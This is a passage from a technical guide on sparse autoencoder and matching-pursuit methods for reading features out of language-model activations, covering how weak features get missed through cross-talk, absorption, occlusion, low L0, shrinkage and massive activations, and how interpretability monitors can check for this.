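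A builder can update the scores without going back to the activation. Picking a feature with score c subtracts c times the cosine between the two features from every other feature's score. In the first round, subtracting 9 × (1, 0.6, −0.5) from (9, 6, −3) gives the second-round scores, (0, 0.6, 1.5). A builder can use the same rule to check a suspicious entry on an existing list by hand.

Matching pursuit also handles the near-synonyms. When the activation is 10s + 4v, picking s first lowers the scores of all twelve near-synonyms from 7 to 0, so v comes second. It can't help when the competing features are actually present and at right angles to one another and to the weak feature. Picking one then leaves the other scores unchanged, so the weak feature still comes last.

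TopK SAEs build on the k-sparse method of Makhzani and Frey, which *Example Selection For Dictionary Learning* describes as an even simpler relative of the pursuit algorithms. The method takes all k features from the first round of scores and never subtracts any feature's contribution, so it is fast but leaves the cross-talk between overlapping features in place.

### Refitting the strengths

Plain matching pursuit found the right two features in two rounds, but it needed more rounds to correct their strengths. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects them immediately. After each pick, it refits the strengths of all the features picked so far by least squares. Once it has s and w, it solves

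xₛ − 0.5x_w = 9

−0.5xₛ + x_w = −3

The right-hand sides are the original raw scores, and the solution is xₛ = 10, x_w = 2. The new residual is at right angles to every feature already picked, so the method never picks the same feature twice. In plain matching pursuit, the residual is guaranteed to be at right angles only to the latest pick.

Solving these equations after every pick takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008, replaces the exact solution with one step. It moves the strengths of all the picked features together in the direction that reduces the error fastest, stopping where the error is lowest along that direction. In the running example, gradient pursuit produces exactly the numbers in the table above, because only one of the two strengths is out of balance at a time. With three or more features,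 it adjusts several strengths at once.

Both methods have versions that require strengths to be zero or positive. SAE features and J-lens decompositions have this constraint because a negative amount of a feature usually has no clear meaning. Allowing negative strengths would also give the fit more ways to reconstruct an activation from the wrong features.

Another approach drops the limit on the number of features and penalises the sum of their strengths instead. *Example Selection For Dictionary Learning* lists it beside the pursuit methods. It suits weak features badly, as the running example shows when the fit minimises half the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths:

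| λ | s | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8.85 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 8.15 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 7.81 | 0.31 | 0 |

The penalty reduces s and w by similar amounts, so w loses a much larger share of its value. It also introduces a small amount of r, which makes up for some of the reduction in s. At λ = 0.8, r already ranks above w, even though r is absent. Training an SAE with this kind of penalty also pushes it to shrink weak features, although its encoder may respond differently.

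A builder who doubts only one entry can refit just that feature and the strong one together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reads two J-lens directions jointly before swapping one concept for another. In the running example, fitting s and r together gives 8.44 for s and 0.94 for r, down from 6. The value for r does not reach zero because the fit leaves out w.

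### The inventory of J-lens words

To inventory the concepts active at one point rather than rank them, the J-lens experiments used gradient pursuit to find a nonnegative combination of k J-lens directions that best rebuilt the activation. The inventory was typically less redundant than the top-k list. After the method subtracts "shark", for example, "whale" keeps only the part of its score that "shark" doesn't explain, so an unrelated word can overtake it.

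The experimenters chose k, the number of directions to count as active, by comparing the J-lens directions with an equally large set of random ones. They increased k until adding another J-lens direction improved the reconstruction less than adding another random one. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, k was close to zero in the first third of the layers, then rose to a median of around 25, where it stayed through the useful band. With k set to the median for each layer, the J-lens directions explained at most 10% more of the activation's variance than the random ones.

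The running example is therefore much easier than a real J-lens decomposition, because s and w rebuilt the whole activation. In the J-lens case, the selected directions can't explain most of the activation, and some of what remains will resemble a J-lens direction by chance. The comparison with random directions shows how much improvement to expect from chance on average, but not which entries in a particular inventory are accidental. An entry picked around 25th place improves the fit hardly more than a random direction would, so a reader shouldn't rely on it without other evidence.

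The 25 entries are not 25 separate ideas. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares this figure with human working memory, which usually holds three or four items. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggest that using output tokens inflates the number, because several words can describe different sides of one object or scene. The experiment with unrelated words, which found one or two words per layer, supports them. Gradient pursuit removes the redundancy that comes from overlapping directions, but if the model represents one idea through several words, the inventory will contain all of them. Grouping related entries before shortening the list would leave more room for a weak, unrelated concept.

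### When greedy selection fails

All the pursuit methods are greedy. They take the best single feature at each step, even if a different choice would have led to a better set. For example, if features p and q are at right angles and both present at strength 1, and the dictionary also has a direction m halfway between them, the scores are 1 for p, 1 for q and 1.41 for m. The method picks m, which rebuilds the activation perfectly, and then stops without reporting p or q.

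A better search would not have helped here, because m alone is the shortest description of the activation. Whether it is the right description depends on how the network uses m. Reporting m is correct if it is a feature in its own right, such as a combination the network uses as a unit, but if the SAE learned m because p and q often occur together, the report omits both p and q.

The method finds the weaker of two features only when it is much weaker than the other. If p has strength 10 and q has strength 2, m scores 8.49 against 10 for p, and the method picks p and then q. But m scores higher than p once q's strength exceeds about 41% of p's. At strengths 10 and 6, m scores 11.3 and is picked first. Orthogonal matching pursuit then picks p, refits, and returns m at 8.49 and p at 4. These two features reconstruct the activation exactly, and two is the correct number, so neither the reconstruction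 error nor the number of features can be used to detect that q is missing.

Theory can rule out such failures if the directions in the dictionary overlap little enough. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions, and let k be the number of features present. The standard condition guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right k features if

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

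Herzet and Soussen (2014), in *Enhanced Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, point out that most guarantees of this kind hold whatever the strengths of the features, so they have to cover the worst case. The problem is easier when strengths fall off steeply, because each strong feature stands out from the rest. Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, show that the condition approaches μ < 1/k when strengths fall off this way. They also prove that, without noise, no guarantee based on μ alone can have a weaker condition.

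With two features present, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2. The running example has a cosine of 0.6, which exceeds both, yet pursuit succeeds. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They depend only on the largest cosine, so they don't take into account that, in the example, r and w don't overlap and s is five times as strong as w.

Orthogonal matching pursuit can fail on the same three directions when only the strengths change. For 10s + 9w, the raw scores are 5.5 for s, 6 for r and 4 for w. The method picks the absent r first, then w, so a report limited to two features omits s, the strongest one present. If the method may pick a third feature, it adds s, and the refit returns 10 for s, 9 for w and 0 for r. Letting the method pick more features than the report will show, and cutting the list only after refitting, can therefore correct some early mistakes.

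Real dictionaries are far from meeting the guarantee's conditions. For the GPT-2 small dictionary, the Welch bound of about 0.036 means the standard condition could cover at most 14 active features, and the relaxed one at most 28. For the guarantee to cover an inventory of 25 J-lens words, every cosine in the vocabulary would have to stay below about 0.02, a limit that words like "shark" and "whale" won't meet.

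Costa and colleagues mention that matching pursuit can find the active components accurately even when μ is large, if strong overlaps occur only within small groups of directions. A vocabulary with clusters of near-synonyms may nearly meet this condition. But the result does not cover a direction like m that lies between two otherwise unrelated features.

### Sparse autoencoders that encode by matching pursuit

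Since 2025, researchers have also trained SAEs that use matching pursuit as the encoder, so the dictionary adapts to the method instead of being given in advance. These SAEs, called MP-SAEs, score features with the decoder's directions, so they have no separate encoder matrix.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* trained MP-SAEs on activations from four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). With the same number of active features, the MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other SAEs for all four models. Features overlapped more across their whole dictionaries, but those selected for any one input overlapped less. Reconstruction also improved with every additional feature selected, as matching pursuit theory predicts. A monitor's operator can therefore lengthen the list of features without retraining the SAE, which was unreliable with a TopK SAE.

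The paper also tested whether the SAEs recovered known features. The test used artificial activations built from 20 concepts, eleven parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. A child could be active only when its parent was. The ordinary ReLU SAE, and a TopK variant that sets its limit per batch, mixed the parent's direction into the child's, which researchers call feature absorption. These SAEs underestimated the parent's activation when the child was active. The MP-SAE recovered all the directions and strengths when concepts on the same level had cosines of 0 or 0.3, and part of the structure at 0.6. At 0.9, every SAE did badly. Only one or two concepts were active at a time, far fewer than in a language model.

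Costa and colleagues ran a companion study on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The features that their MP-SAE picked first had high activations and looked like whole digits, while later picks had lower activations and added individual pen strokes. The size of an activation in such an SAE partly reflects how early the method picked the feature, so a magnitude-ranked list would put the whole digits at the top and the strokes that distinguish one example from another at the bottom.

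Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger test on artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. The features were correlated and arranged in a hierarchy. Each SAE had room for only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have room for fewer features than truly exist. The MP-SAEs again had the most accurate reconstruction, but they were poor at matching the true directions and at detecting when a feature was active. The best SAE at detection was a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.88.

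To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. The MP-SAEs reconstructed them more accurately but matched the true features less closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAEs had learned to use accidental overlaps to reduce the error. This can happen because a direction between two features, such as m, reconstructs their sum without representing either feature.

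Every SAE design had trouble detecting weak activations. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from input to input, the SAEs matched the true directions better but were worse at detecting whether a feature was present. They explain that strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones become hard to distinguish from the interference of other features.

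Results on a real language model are similar. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a post by David Chanin, describes MP-SAEs trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They reconstructed the activations better than other SAEs with the same average number of active features. But classifiers that used only one or 16 of their features did worse across more than 140 datasets, and a standard test showed more feature absorption. This conflicts with the result on an artificial hierarchy in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. One possible reason is that the small experiment had a direction available for every concept, while an SAE on a language model has too few. Chanin calls the post informal rather than rigorous, and he is also the first author of *SynthSAEBench*, which reported the other negative result, so an independent replication would be valuable.

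These findings are evidence against training a dictionary with matching pursuit. They are weaker evidence against using pursuit to read an existing dictionary, such as the J-lens vocabulary, because its directions can't adapt to reduce the error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reads an SAE's dictionary this way by keeping the trained decoder, ignoring the encoder, and running gradient pursuit on each activation. A builder can try this on an existing monitor without training and compare the resulting features with the encoder's on the same text. The labels then need checking, because whoever wrote them looked at examples chosen by the encoder's activations.

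*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* also avoids the one-pass encoder. It builds its dictionary from activations, adding one whenever matching pursuit can't reconstruct it closely enough from the existing entries. This takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which made it practical for Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model. But each entry is a whole activation, which may mix several features.

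In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) derive both the feature strengths and the dictionary from a single probabilistic objective. On artificial data, their method, BeFOND, recovered the dictionary and detected rare features better than SAEs with one-pass encoders, and its advantage grew as features overlapped more. MP-SAEs got worse as overlap increased, so the problem may be their greedy procedure rather than iterative encoding in general. BeFOND's detection result is for rare features, which aren't necessarily weak.

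Computing time may determine whether a monitor that runs continuously can use pursuit. Chanin's MP-SAEs took about 24 hours to train, compared with about 2 for an ordinary SAE, and could take more than 100 without a limit on the number of picks. Each pick takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, so a list of 50 features requires about fifty passes per token. Storing the cosines between all pairs of features in advance reduces the computation per pick. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, that table has about a billion entries and takes up roughly four gigabytes, but for 34 million features it would be about a million times larger. Running pursuit only on the few hundred features with the highest raw scores is faster and removes false entries such as r, but it can't recover w, which had the lowest raw score of the three and would not have been included.

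## Checking that the dictionary contains the weak feature

Joint decomposition recovered w in the running example because w was in the dictionary. If w is missing from it, the best available fit is the earlier one with s and r alone, 8.44 for s and 0.94 for r. This fit accounts for 97% of the activation's squared length, which is excellent by the usual measure, but it includes a feature that is absent and omits w, which is present. Changing the ranking or the length of the list cannot recover w.

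An SAE's entries are the directions that training happened to produce, so they can differ from the features the network uses. A weak feature may have no entry, or it may share one with something else.

### Why training favours large features

An SAE is trained to reduce its squared error. Suppose a feature is at right angles to all the others and has strength x on a share p of tokens. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds about px² to the average squared error, though the decoder's offset can reduce this slightly. Omitting a feature with strength 10 adds 100p, while omitting one with strength 2 adds 4p, so the weaker feature has to appear 25 times as often to be equally worth learning. This calculation doesn't include the feature's effect on the model's output.

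A penalty on the size of activations widens the gap between the strong and weak features. If the SAE minimises half the squared error plus λ times the activation, the best activation for an isolated feature of strength x is x − λ, and a dictionary entry for that feature lowers the loss by ½(x − λ)². With λ = 1, the reduction is 40.5 for the strong feature and 0.5 for the weak one, a ratio of 81 to 1. An entry for a feature weaker than λ doesn't lower the loss at all, so its best activation is zero.

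A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but only the k selected entries receive updates at each token. An entry for a weak feature is seldom selected, so it gets little training. Limited capacity can also keep a weak feature out of the dictionary. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models may represent far more features than the largest dictionaries can hold, so training favors leaving out influential features if omitting them usually causes only a small error.

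### Two names in one activation

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a case of this in GPT-2 small. The model was tested on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". One of its attention heads helps by copying the right name to the output. At the last word of the sentence, this head computes a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens it attends to. The query contains both the answer name (Mary) and the repeated name (John). Removing either name from the query changed the difference between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5, so both affect the result by similar amounts.

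The researchers knew which names each sentence contained, so they could compute a reference direction for every name in each role by averaging the queries from all sentences with that name in that role and subtracting the overall average. They then trained SAEs on the same queries and counted a name as found if some entry detected it with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The SAEs often had an entry for all 216 answer names, but never for more than 22 repeated names.

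This result held across different dictionary sizes and as the sparsity penalty varied by a factor of a hundred. The largest dictionaries had 8,192 entries, although about 500 reference directions were enough to describe the task. The training set had 100,000 sentences, more than the number of possible combinations of names and word order. A shortage of dictionary entries or data therefore doesn't explain why the repeated names were missing.

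The reference directions for the answer names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. To test whether this difference in length was the cause, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the answer name's direction from each query and trained new SAEs. As they increased the fraction from 0 to 1, the SAEs found steadily more of the repeated names and fewer of the answer names. The researchers call this effect feature occlusion. It happens during training, whereas the cross-talk described in the previous section distorts the scores of features already in the dictionary.

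They also built a toy model in which size was the only difference between two groups of vectors. Each artificial activation was the sum of one random vector from a "large" group and one from a "small" group, with average lengths copied from the two sets of names. At an F1 threshold of 0.9, the SAEs easily learned an entry for each large vector but had more trouble with the small ones. The difference shrank at lower thresholds and eventually disappeared, so the SAEs did have entries for the small vectors, though imprecise ones. In GPT-2, however, most of the repeated names failed even at 0.5. The shrinking experiment shows that size contributes to occlusion, but something else about the real activations probably makes it worse.

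The study covers one task and one language model, its evidence for occlusion comes from a single head, and its SAEs used the older penalty on activation size. It also found the opposite problem, in which the SAEs split a yes-or-no attribute, the order of the names in the sentence, among ten or more entries. These entries have no clear meaning and are each active on a small subset of sentences, so someone reading a monitor could see one of them without recognising the attribute.

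### General features absorbed by specific ones

Some features have a clearly labelled entry that doesn't activate on particular inputs, for no obvious reason. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to features that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" and "short". Both features are present whenever the word "short" appears, so an SAE with a separate entry for each needs two active entries to represent the word. It can use only one if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the entry for "short" and switches off the general entry whenever "short" is active. If both features have strength 1 and are at right angles, this reduces the sum of the activations from 2 to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. This effect, called feature absorption, also appeared in the parent-and-child test in the previous section.

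A toy experiment showed that a hierarchy between features is enough to make an SAE's entry for one feature miss some of its occurrences. The SAE had four entries for four features at right angles, and it recovered all four when they appeared independently. The researchers then changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only together with feature 0. After this change, the entry for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 became a mixture of both features.

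Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by giving it prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. They trained a probe on the activations for each letter and compared it with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. In one SAE, the main entry for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", while an entry for variants of "short" did. The second entry's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the entry before ablating it.

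They defined an absorption rate as follows:

1. Find the entry, or the small group of entries, that best detects the letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right.
3. On each of these words, estimate the effect of ablating each active entry.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the entry with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
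5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe's F1 score. As with artificial activations, sparser SAEs gave fewer false alarms but more misses.

The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out words where several entries share the absorbed feature or where the main entry is weakly active. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a later post, shows that the general entry is sometimes weakly active and sometimes silent when the relative strengths of the general and the specific feature vary. Absorption also occurred when the two features didn't always appear together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A weakly active entry may be as bad as a silent one for a magnitude-ranked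 monitor, because it can drop below the cut-off when a specific case of the feature is present.

If the general direction is known, for instance from a probe, a monitor can recover some of what the general entry misses. It multiplies each active entry's contribution to the reconstruction by the cosine between that entry's direction and the general one, then adds up the results. On "short", the general entry contributes nothing to this sum, but the "short" entry does. The total is subject to the same cross-talk as any other raw score.

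### Too few active features

An SAE's L0 is the average number of entries it activates per token. The builder sets it directly in a TopK SAE and through the strength of a penalty in most others. Until 2025, researchers mostly treated this choice as a trade-off between a simpler description (lower L0) and a more accurate reconstruction (higher L0). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a low L0 also changes what the entries represent.

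Suppose features a and b are at right angles, both have strength 1, and the SAE may activate only one entry. With a pure entry for b, the squared error is 1 when both are present and 0 when b is alone. Tilting the entry by 10 degrees towards a lowers the first error to 0.66 and raises the second only to 0.03. If a and b often appear together, the tilt reduces the average error. The decoder's offset already covers the average amount of a, so the entry tilts towards a if a is more common than usual when b is present, and away from a if it is less common.

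In the paper's smallest experiment, five features at right angles were each present in 40% of the activations, so two were present on average. Feature 0 tended to appear with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the entries for the other four each included part of feature 0, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When feature 0 instead tended to appear without the others, the four entries included a negative amount of it.

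The effect on a monitor can be large because a small part of a strong feature is still a large number. Suppose v is a weak feature at right angles to s, and the SAE's entry for v has taken in 0.3 of s, positive or negative. Scaling the entry back to length 1 and reading along its direction gives these scores:

| Entry learned for v | Activation 2v | Activation 10s | Activation 10s + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
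| v | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| v + 0.3s | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| v − 0.3s | 1.9 | −2.9 | −1.0 |

With the positive mixture, the entry scores higher when only s is present than when only v is. With the negative mixture, s masks v, even though the network stores the two at right angles. A trained encoder can correct some of this by reading along other directions, but the labels and any steering would still be based on a mixture.

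A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, every entry was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some entries were mixtures, but many were correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant discarding the correct one.

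The starting L0 also mattered. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect entries at the end. Starting high is therefore safer when the right L0 is unknown.

In a real language model, nobody knows how many features are present. As a substitute, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the dictionary's entries overlap, since entries that have taken in parts of the same features become more alike. For a dictionary with h entries, the measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

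c = (2 / (h(h − 1))) × the sum over all pairs i < j of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. c rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few SAE entries also did best at an L0 of around 200 when tested on more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

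Their evidence rules out low L0 values more convincingly than it identifies the best one. For one layer of Gemma, c was nearly flat over a wide range, and at high L0 it did not closely track the classifiers' performance. An L0 of 750 seemed too high for some entries and too low for others. The first-letter study found the best single entries for letters at much lower values, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second. That study used different SAEs and a narrow task, and its authors warned against reading an optimum from their plots, but the disagreement suggests that the best L0 depends on the feature.

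Correcting L0 does not remove all mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer entries than there are true features also merges correlated features, again because this improves the reconstruction. They consider it almost certain that the features in language models are correlated and outnumber an SAE's entries. A wider dictionary should reduce this kind of mixing, but wider SAEs showed more absorption in the first-letter experiments.

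### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE from the previous section has a nested dictionary, whose small inner part must reconstruct the activation without the rest. This should discourage absorption. If the "starts with S" entry is in the inner part and the "short" entry is not, the inner part has to represent the first letter of the word "short" without the "short" entry, so silencing "starts with S" increases the inner reconstruction error.

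The nested dictionary's lead at detecting features in *SynthSAEBench* supports this design. Those tests included both correlated features and a hierarchy, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reduced absorption. The inner part is also a very narrow dictionary, which exposes it to the merging described in *Feature Hedging*. Its few latents will tend to go to features that explain a lot of variance, so a general but weak feature may end up in the outer part, where the nesting gives it less protection.

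### Shrunken activations

The penalty on activation size also reduces the values of features that the SAE has learned correctly, an effect known as shrinkage or feature suppression. As in the penalised fits of the previous section, a weak feature loses a larger share of its value than a strong one, so a fixed threshold is more likely to exclude it.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* identifies shrinkage as a cause of poor reconstructions. It cites an early result on Pythia-70M, in which replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40. This increase reflects every kind of reconstruction error, so it is an upper limit on the damage from shrinkage alone.

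Later designs avoid most of this shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, which decides separately which entries are active and how strongly. TopK SAEs limit the number of active entries, and JumpReLU SAEs penalise that number while giving each entry its own threshold, so neither design's training pushes active entries to be smaller. Even so, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstructions of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations. This may not be shrinkage in the strict sense, because a reconstruction that gets every active entry exactly right but omits other features is also too short. If the omitted part is at right angles to the rest and makes up 19% of the squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter.

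### The unexplained part

The SAE's error is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂. If a feature has no dictionary entry, at least part of it will be in this error vector, which most monitors discard.

Engels and colleagues studied the error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector, which explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, this linear part of the error was smaller for larger dictionaries with the same L0, while the rest stayed about the same. The researchers infer that the additional features that larger SAEs learn are mostly in the linear part. In support of this, a new SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the rest, and its entries scored about five percentage points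 higher on interpretability.

When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. This limits what better decomposition can achieve with an existing dictionary.

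A monitor can use the error in three ways:

- *Its size.* An unusually large error may mean that a token involves something the dictionary lacks. However, larger SAEs mostly struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a fixed threshold would mainly flag text that is hard for any SAE. A linear probe on the activation can predict 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and a monitor could flag tokens where the error exceeds this prediction. The probe has to be fitted on text without the missing feature, or it may learn to expect the feature's contribution.
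- *Its direction.* If labelled examples give the direction of a suspected feature, the monitor can score the error against it. In the running example with w missing from the dictionary, the raw score of w is −3, but its score on the error is 1.2, which has the right sign.
- *A second dictionary.* A builder can train another SAE on the linear part of the error and add its entries to the monitor.

Engels and colleagues did not test any of these as a monitor, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate. The error also contains much more than one missing feature, and in a real SAE the score of 1.2 could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

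### Training on gradients

With the remedies so far, whether the SAE learns a feature still depends on the feature's size. Olmo and colleagues changed this by taking the feature's influence into account during training. In GPT-2, they found that the length of a random change to an activation was only weakly related to the change's effect on the model's prediction loss. The effect could vary up to a thousandfold depending on the direction of the change. A gradient estimate was generally a more accurate guide to the effect than the change's length, especially for small changes and in later layers.

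Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing the k active entries. If z is an entry's activation before selection and g is the rate at which the loss changes along its direction, the SAE keeps the k entries with the largest values of

z + βz|g|

and sets the others to zero. The number β controls how much influence counts. Suppose z is 10 for a strong feature and 2 for a weak one, and g is 0.1 and 5. With β = 0, this is an ordinary TopK SAE, which ranks the strong feature first. With β = 1, the values are 11 and 12, so the weak feature comes first. Training still minimises the reconstruction error, but the SAE has to do it with influential entries, and only those entries receive updates.

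On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs, and substituting their reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions slightly less. With 32 active entries, 34% of the gradient SAE's dictionary was dead (inactive for five batches in a row), compared with 43% for TopK. The largest difference was in steering. Adding an entry's direction to the activation raised the probability of the words associated with that entry over five times as much, on average, as with a TopK SAE, and changed the probabilities of other words less. This was mostly because fewer entries had no effect, not because a few had very large effects. Three human raters found the entries of both SAEs about equally interpretable.

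The study doesn't show that a gradient SAE recovers a particular weak feature that a TopK SAE misses. Steering also tests a dictionary entry at a strength the experimenter chose. The repeated names in GPT-2 would be a good test, because they are known to influence the output and an ordinary SAE is known to miss most of them.

The method also has drawbacks for a monitor. Choosing the active entries requires running the rest of the model and computing a gradient for every activation. The loss depends on the next token in the text, so the monitor can't run until that token is known. A feature that matters only in rare situations may also have a small gradient on ordinary training text, in which case the new rule gives it little advantage.

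### A check for an existing dictionary

A reader can test whether an existing SAE represents a particular feature without training a new one. This requires a few hundred texts with the feature and a few hundred similar texts without it. The reader uses half of the texts to choose dictionary entries and the other half to measure their performance, because the best of 30,000 entries can look good by chance on a small sample.

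1. *Find the direction.* Subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it. Train a probe on the same data. If the probe fails as well, the activation may not contain the feature in linear form at this layer, and the dictionary is not to blame.
2. *Look for an entry.* Find the entry that best separates the two groups, then the best small group of entries. If the probe does well and the SAE's entries do not, the feature is missing or scattered. If a group does much better than any single entry, the feature is split, and the monitor should treat the group as one item.
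3. *Locate the difference.* Repeat the subtraction in step 1 with the reconstructions instead of the activations, and measure both differences along the direction from step 1. If the activations differ by 2 and the reconstructions by 0.4, the SAE has kept a fifth of the feature, and the rest is in the error.
4. *Read the misses.* Collect the texts that the probe detects and the best entry does not. If a more specific entry is active on them and has a positive cosine with the direction, ablate it to see whether it has absorbed the feature.
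5. *Test for mixing.* Run the entry on texts that contain a strong, related feature but not the weak one. If it is regularly active there, it may be a mixture. If SAEs with other L0 values exist for the same layer, compare their average absolute cosines and avoid those on the steep rise at low L0.

The examples in steps 1 to 4 should include the specific cases where the feature matters most. An SAE entry that detects "starts with S" on a hundred common words can still fail to activate on "short", and the test will reveal this only if "short" is among the examples.

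## Removing differences of scale before ranking

A weak feature can have its own dictionary entry and an accurate score and still be left off the list, because the monitor compares numbers on different scales. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding texts on which two language models perform differently, notes that SAE features can differ in the range and distribution of their activations. An activation of 5 may be routine for one feature and very unusual for another. Typical activation size also varies by layer and token position. A raw ranking therefore partly reflects which features, layers and positions usually have large activations.

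### Massive activations

The most extreme differences of scale come from a few entries of the activation vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were massive. They were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

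The model depends on these entries, although they contain almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy. The entries act as constants that draw the attention of later layers to particular tokens.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) has since traced the cause to a single layer, and mainly to that layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one entry in the network's input, at a position fixed for each model, switches the effect on. Someone building a monitor can therefore look up the affected coordinates once per model, but the affected tokens vary from text to text.

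A few outliers can account for most of the variance. As with the easy and hard features, a shift of length D on a share p of tokens contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. Suppose one token in 100 is shifted by 300 along a single direction, and everything else has a total variance of 100. The outliers contribute 0.0099 × 90,000 = 891, which is about 90% of the total. The direction with the most variance, the first principal component (PC1), then mainly separates the outliers from the other tokens.

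### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how massive activations affect SAEs in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For most models, they trained five TopK SAEs on the same data, each with 64 active features per token and a different random seed.

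Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random, although one would expect important features to appear in every run. They ranked features by ablation damage, the rise in the model's prediction loss when they set one feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. A feature had a match if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it.

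Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models gave similar results, and the Llama models showed a milder version. In the Gemma models, where PC1 held the least variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. Across the models, fewer of the top features tended to recur when PC1 held more of the variance (correlation −0.93).

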